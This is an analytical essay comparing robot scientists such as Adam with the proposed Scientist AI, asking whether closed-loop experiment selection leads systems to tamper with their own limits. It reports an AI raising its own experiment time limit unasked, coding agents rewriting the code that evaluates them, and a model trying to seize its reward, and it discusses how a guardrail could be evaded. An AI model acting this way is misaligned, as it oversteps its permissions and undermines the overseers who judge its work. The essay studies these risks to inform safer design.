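Adam is a robot laboratory for yeast research. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) reported in *The automation of science* that it had proposed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them by itself. Biologists knew that yeast contains certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) but not which genes produce them.

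*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam looks for these genes. Adam first searches for yeast genes that resemble those responsible for the same enzyme in other organisms. For each candidate, it deduces a nutrient that should affect the growth of yeast lacking that gene. Robot arms prepare samples of the altered yeast and of ordinary yeast, with and without the nutrient, and instruments measure how cloudy each sample becomes as the yeast grows. Software then decides whether the results support the hypothesis, and its conclusion can update the yeast model that Adam uses to form its next hypotheses. People only have to supply yeast and materials. Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested, which concerned 13 enzymes.

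Adam also had an explicit rule for selecting experiments, at least in its early work on one group of yeast's chemical reactions. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, the aim was to minimise the total cost of identifying all the genes. If $H$ is the set of hypotheses still in play and $T$ the set of available trials, the lowest expected cost of finishing is

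$$EC(H,T) = \min_{t \in T}\Big[\,C_t + p(t)\,EC(H_t,\,T - t) + (1-p(t))\,EC(H_{\bar t},\,T - t)\Big].$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost of trial $t$ and $p(t)$ is the probability that its outcome is positive. $H_t$ contains the hypotheses that survive a positive outcome, and $H_{\bar t}$ those that survive a negative one. An exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of trials grows, so Adam's designers used an approximation.

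Suppose four genes are equally likely to be the right one and each trial costs 1. Testing the genes one at a time costs 2.25 on average. A trial that separates two of the genes from the other two, followed by one more trial, always costs 2, so the rule starts with the splitting trial. If the splitting trial cost 2, testing one gene at a time would be cheaper. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) reports that Adam needed fewer experiments than other selection methods, including choosing by cost alone.

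Adam therefore chose experiments in a closed loop, using a rule with an explicit goal. But this process could not produce an edit to the robot's limits, because Adam's design code only combines yeast strains with nutrients and lays them out on a plate.

Bayesian optimisers in automated laboratories are similar. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* describes one from 2021 that remotely controlled a robot in another organisation's laboratory. It optimised a test of enzyme activity after trying only 7% of possible combinations of settings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions AlphaFlow, which optimises chemical reactions in a closed loop using reinforcement learning. Even a system trained with rewards for its results can't edit a limit if it can only output chemical settings. The same applies to the language model in Coscientist's reaction test.

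A model can interfere without choosing between experiments or having a hypothesis to test. In the tasks that Wu and Tang studied, for example, coding agents can rewrite the code that evaluates their work. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's report that one of its models tried and failed to gain control of its own reward.

In the table, interference appears only in systems that can edit the conditions, whether or not they choose experiments. Choosing experiments is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for interference, but might still make it more common.

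The left-hand column is less informative than it looks. Adam could not edit a limit, so its good record doesn't show what it would have done if it could. Adam also runs on logic and statistics, so it is a poor match for a system built around a language model. The lower row isn't an entirely clean comparison either, because a coding agent that tries a change, runs the tests and tries again is doing something that resembles choosing experiments.

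A better comparison would use the same language model in both groups. In the first group, the model would choose its own experiments, and the script would contain a time limit that it can edit. In the second, the model would receive those same experiments as a fixed list, with the same script, time limit and error messages. The experiments need to match because a model that chooses its own may pick longer ones and so time out more often.

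If the model raised the time limit after 30% of time-outs in the first group and 28% in the second, choosing experiments would hardly matter. Rates of 30% and 5% would be good evidence that choosing matters. The difference would probably be small, since the request to fix the code is the same in both groups. But a model with its own plan in the prompt might be more reluctant to cut the experiment short.

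### How the Scientist AI would choose experiments

Bengio and colleagues describe research with the Scientist AI as a cycle. Its world model assigns probabilities, called the *posterior*, to competing theories. The system proposes experiments that would help tell the theories apart, and people carry out or simulate them. The results are added to the dataset, and the cycle repeats.

There are too many possible experiments to calculate the information gain of each one, so the 2025 paper proposes training two extra neural networks. One is an estimator, which takes a description of an experiment and returns its expected gain. It learns from artificial examples. A program samples a candidate experiment $d$, then a theory $h$ from the posterior, and then an outcome $y$ that the theory makes likely. The Scientist AI supplies the probabilities for calculating

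$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid h, d)}{p(y \mid d)},$$

which compares how likely the outcome is under this theory with how likely it is overall. The average of this quantity over theories and outcomes is the information gain, and the estimator learns to predict it.

In the earlier example of a failed training run, repeating the run at a lower learning rate gives the result each explanation predicts 90% of the time when that explanation is true, and each result has an overall probability of one half. An outcome that fits the sampled theory scores $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.848, and one that doesn't scores −2.322. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or 0.531 bits, which matches the direct calculation.

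The other network, a generator, proposes the experiments. It is a GFlowNet, which means it is trained to propose each possible experiment with a probability proportional to a score. The score rises with the experiment's estimated information gain, so the generator proposes informative experiments more often but doesn't always propose the best one.

Sampling gives some protection against errors in the estimator. Suppose 999 experiments each have an estimated gain of 0.5 bits, and the estimator mistakenly gives one useless experiment 2 bits. A selector that takes the maximum will choose the useless experiment every time, while a generator that samples in proportion to the estimated gain will choose it 0.4% of the time.

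It gives much less protection against edits to time limits. Of the three experiments in the earlier example, the one that needed a longer time limit gained 1 bit, and the other two gained 0.531 and 0.029 bits. A generator that sampled in proportion to these gains would propose the experiment with the longer limit 64% of the time. If its designers used the fourth power of the gain to favour good experiments more strongly, it would propose that experiment 93% of the time. The 2025 paper mentions that adjusting such settings can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser.

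The number of options also matters. Suppose the generator can describe 100 ordinary experiments that gain 0.5 bits each and 1,000 experiments that change their own conditions and gain 1 bit each. If it sampled in proportion to gain, it would propose the second kind about 95% of the time.

The claim that the two systems are alike is mostly wrong about the predictor but partly right about the generator. The predictor returns probabilities, and its training never rewards it for causing anything. Training does give the generator a preference for informative experiments, but the designers specified that preference, and the generator can act on it only through the experiments it can describe.

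If people run the experiments but simply carry out whatever the generator proposes, the loop is still closed, because no human decision comes between one result and the next experiment. People could review each proposal, but this becomes difficult at the speed of an automated laboratory. Adam can set up as many as 1,000 experiments in a day, or one every 86 seconds.

### What the designers concede

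Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the design could produce an agent if the system's outputs and new observations are fed back into the next query. They also concede that asking the Scientist AI for plans of action could bring back instrumental goals even without an explicit reward, because sampling plans with a high probability might work much like maximising a reward. An experimental protocol is a kind of plan, so this concern also applies to the generator.

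Their research cycle comes close to such feedback, since results return to the system and influence what it proposes next. In the 2026 paper, however, Bengio and colleagues say that observations made after the predictor goes into use may enter only a later, larger dataset for a separate training run, leaving the current predictor unchanged. Waiting for a new predictor may be practical when experiments take months, but an automated laboratory produces results much faster, and its operators would be tempted to put them straight into the next query.

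The 2026 paper also answers the objection that a competitive AI system would have to run experiments and adapt as it goes. It assigns that work to people or to scaffold code that people can inspect. The scaffold may search databases or run simulations, as long as the results reach the predictor only as information for the current query. Training must not reward the predictor for the effects of its requests. If a learned component chooses the requests, it should be judged only on whether they make the predictor's probabilities more accurate.

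The paper's main theorem helps to explain this strictness. It bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Designers start training from a random predictor. If random predictors are grouped by approximate training error, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are made up, and according to the paper, neither $R$ nor $C$ can be computed directly in practice.

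The reason given for expecting $C$ to be small is that training contains no signal about the consequences of using a predictor. Rewarding the predictor whenever its experiments succeeded would add such a signal, and that reason would no longer hold. An experiment selector would then be much more worrying, but because of the training, not the selecting.

Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic scaffolds built around the predictor to future work, and they assume that nobody has chosen the data adversarially. An experiment selector helps decide which observations enter the next dataset, so anyone who adds one has to check this assumption again.

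### Whether the design could rule out tampering

The 2025 paper says that when the Scientist AI designs real-world experiments, its designers must prevent it from tampering with the sources of its information gain. The paper proposes excluding such tampering from the experiment's scope and treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it assesses the experiment. Whether this would work depends on the kind of tampering.

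Faking a result shouldn't help an experiment get selected if the predictor is accurate. Suppose an experiment involves jamming a thermometer at 20 degrees. The thermometer will read 20 whichever theory is true, so the reading gives no information about which one is. The generator would favour this experiment only if the estimator were wrong about it.

Raising a time limit is different, because a long experiment that finishes can provide real information. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't rule out limit edits.

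The surest way to rule them out is to restrict the language in which the system describes experiments, as Adam's designers did. But a restricted system can also miss things. Adam wrongly concluded that a gene called YIL033C produces the enzyme glutaminase, and tests with 11 nutrients seemed to confirm it. Sparkes and colleagues explain that the gene helps regulate metabolism, which could account for the same results. Adam's model of yeast could not represent that kind of regulation, so this explanation was never among its hypotheses.

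In that case the restriction was on hypotheses, but restricting the choice of experiments would have similar drawbacks. Researchers who want broader discoveries have a reason to widen the language for describing experiments, perhaps until the system can propose any experiment it can write as a program. The system could then also write a program that changes the experiment's own time limit.

Treating the AI's computations as external would remove any apparent benefit from changing its own code. But The AI Scientist very likely changed the experiment script, which is part of the experiment. Bengio and colleagues also want to exclude changes to the environment "in unintended ways". Someone would have to specify which changes are unintended, and that is hard to do in advance because the experimenter sometimes wants a longer run. Bengio and colleagues also warn that if a hypothetical world contradicts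 the training data, the predictor's probabilities for it may be undefined, and almost any answer could then seem valid.

A guardrail could catch some of the remaining cases. In the proposed design, another instance of the Scientist AI estimates the risk of a proposed experiment, and the system rejects it if the risk is too high. If the generator proposed 10,000 experiments, 100 of which would change their own conditions without permission, and the guardrail missed 2% of those 100, two would get through.

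The miss rate could become much worse if the designers rewarded the generator only for proposals that the guardrail approved. Training would then favour edits that the guardrail misses. The designers could avoid this by keeping the guardrail's verdicts out of the generator's training, and by enforcing the time limit in a harness that no proposed experiment can change.

The exclusion should therefore hold for narrow experiments with a fixed format, much as it did for Adam, but it is still a proposal that needs testing for experiments the system writes as ordinary text or code.

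### A weaker argument that survives

A weaker argument concerns only the system as a whole, not what happens inside the predictor. A closed loop gives the system a memory of earlier results, ways to act and a standing task. A capable predictor at its core lets the system pursue that task over many steps. The system is therefore agentic to some degree, whether or not the predictor was agentic before it was put in the loop.

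This argument would apply to the Scientist AI even if The AI Scientist's edit to the limit was only error repair.

The best argument that the evidence carries over comes from Bengio and colleagues, who designed the Scientist AI. They say that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having a program carry out the answers. The predictor can be honest throughout. If the program asks what a researcher determined to finish by Friday would do about a time-out, "Raise the limit" may well be the accurate answer. If the program then raises the limit, the system has changed the limit although its predictor had no preference about it. A more accurate predictor would only make such a system more effective.

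People who build and study automated laboratories also tend to attribute agency to the whole system. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King, one of Adam's builders, defines an AI scientist as an intelligent agent that observes the world through experiments, and he distinguishes such systems from enlarged prediction programs. *Who's Working On It?*, an essay on AI-controlled experiments, argues that an important difference between AIs and humans disappears once an AI can suggest experiments, see the results and try again. Its reason is that experiments teach cause and effect, whereas existing data may show only correlations. This claim is about learning rather than goals, but a system that knows what causes what can also pursue its task more effectively.

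The main objection is that the conclusion is too weak to be worrying. Adam and the Bayesian optimisers fit the description, but they pose no risk of taking over a laboratory, because people specified their goals and gave them a small set of actions. *Automating the practice of science* includes diagrams of Adam and two later systems that mark the knowledge and processes researchers provided. The edit to the limit alarmed people because nobody had asked for it, but the weaker argument gives no reason to expect a loop to create aims that nobody supplied.

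This objection is convincing for systems like Adam, where both the goal and the allowed actions are formal and narrow. It is less convincing when the task is an instruction such as "find out why the training failed" and the system can write any code. In practice, the core will then make many of the decisions about which ways of carrying out the instruction are acceptable. The system can take steps that nobody asked for because they are useful for the assigned task.

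The weaker argument therefore gives a good reason to be careful with open-ended loops, even when the predictor has no goals. But the choice of predictor still matters. If the developers rewrote the scaffold to prevent limit edits, a predictor without goals would give them an honest estimate of whether the new scaffold could raise a limit, while a core that wanted more computing time would have a reason to mislead them.
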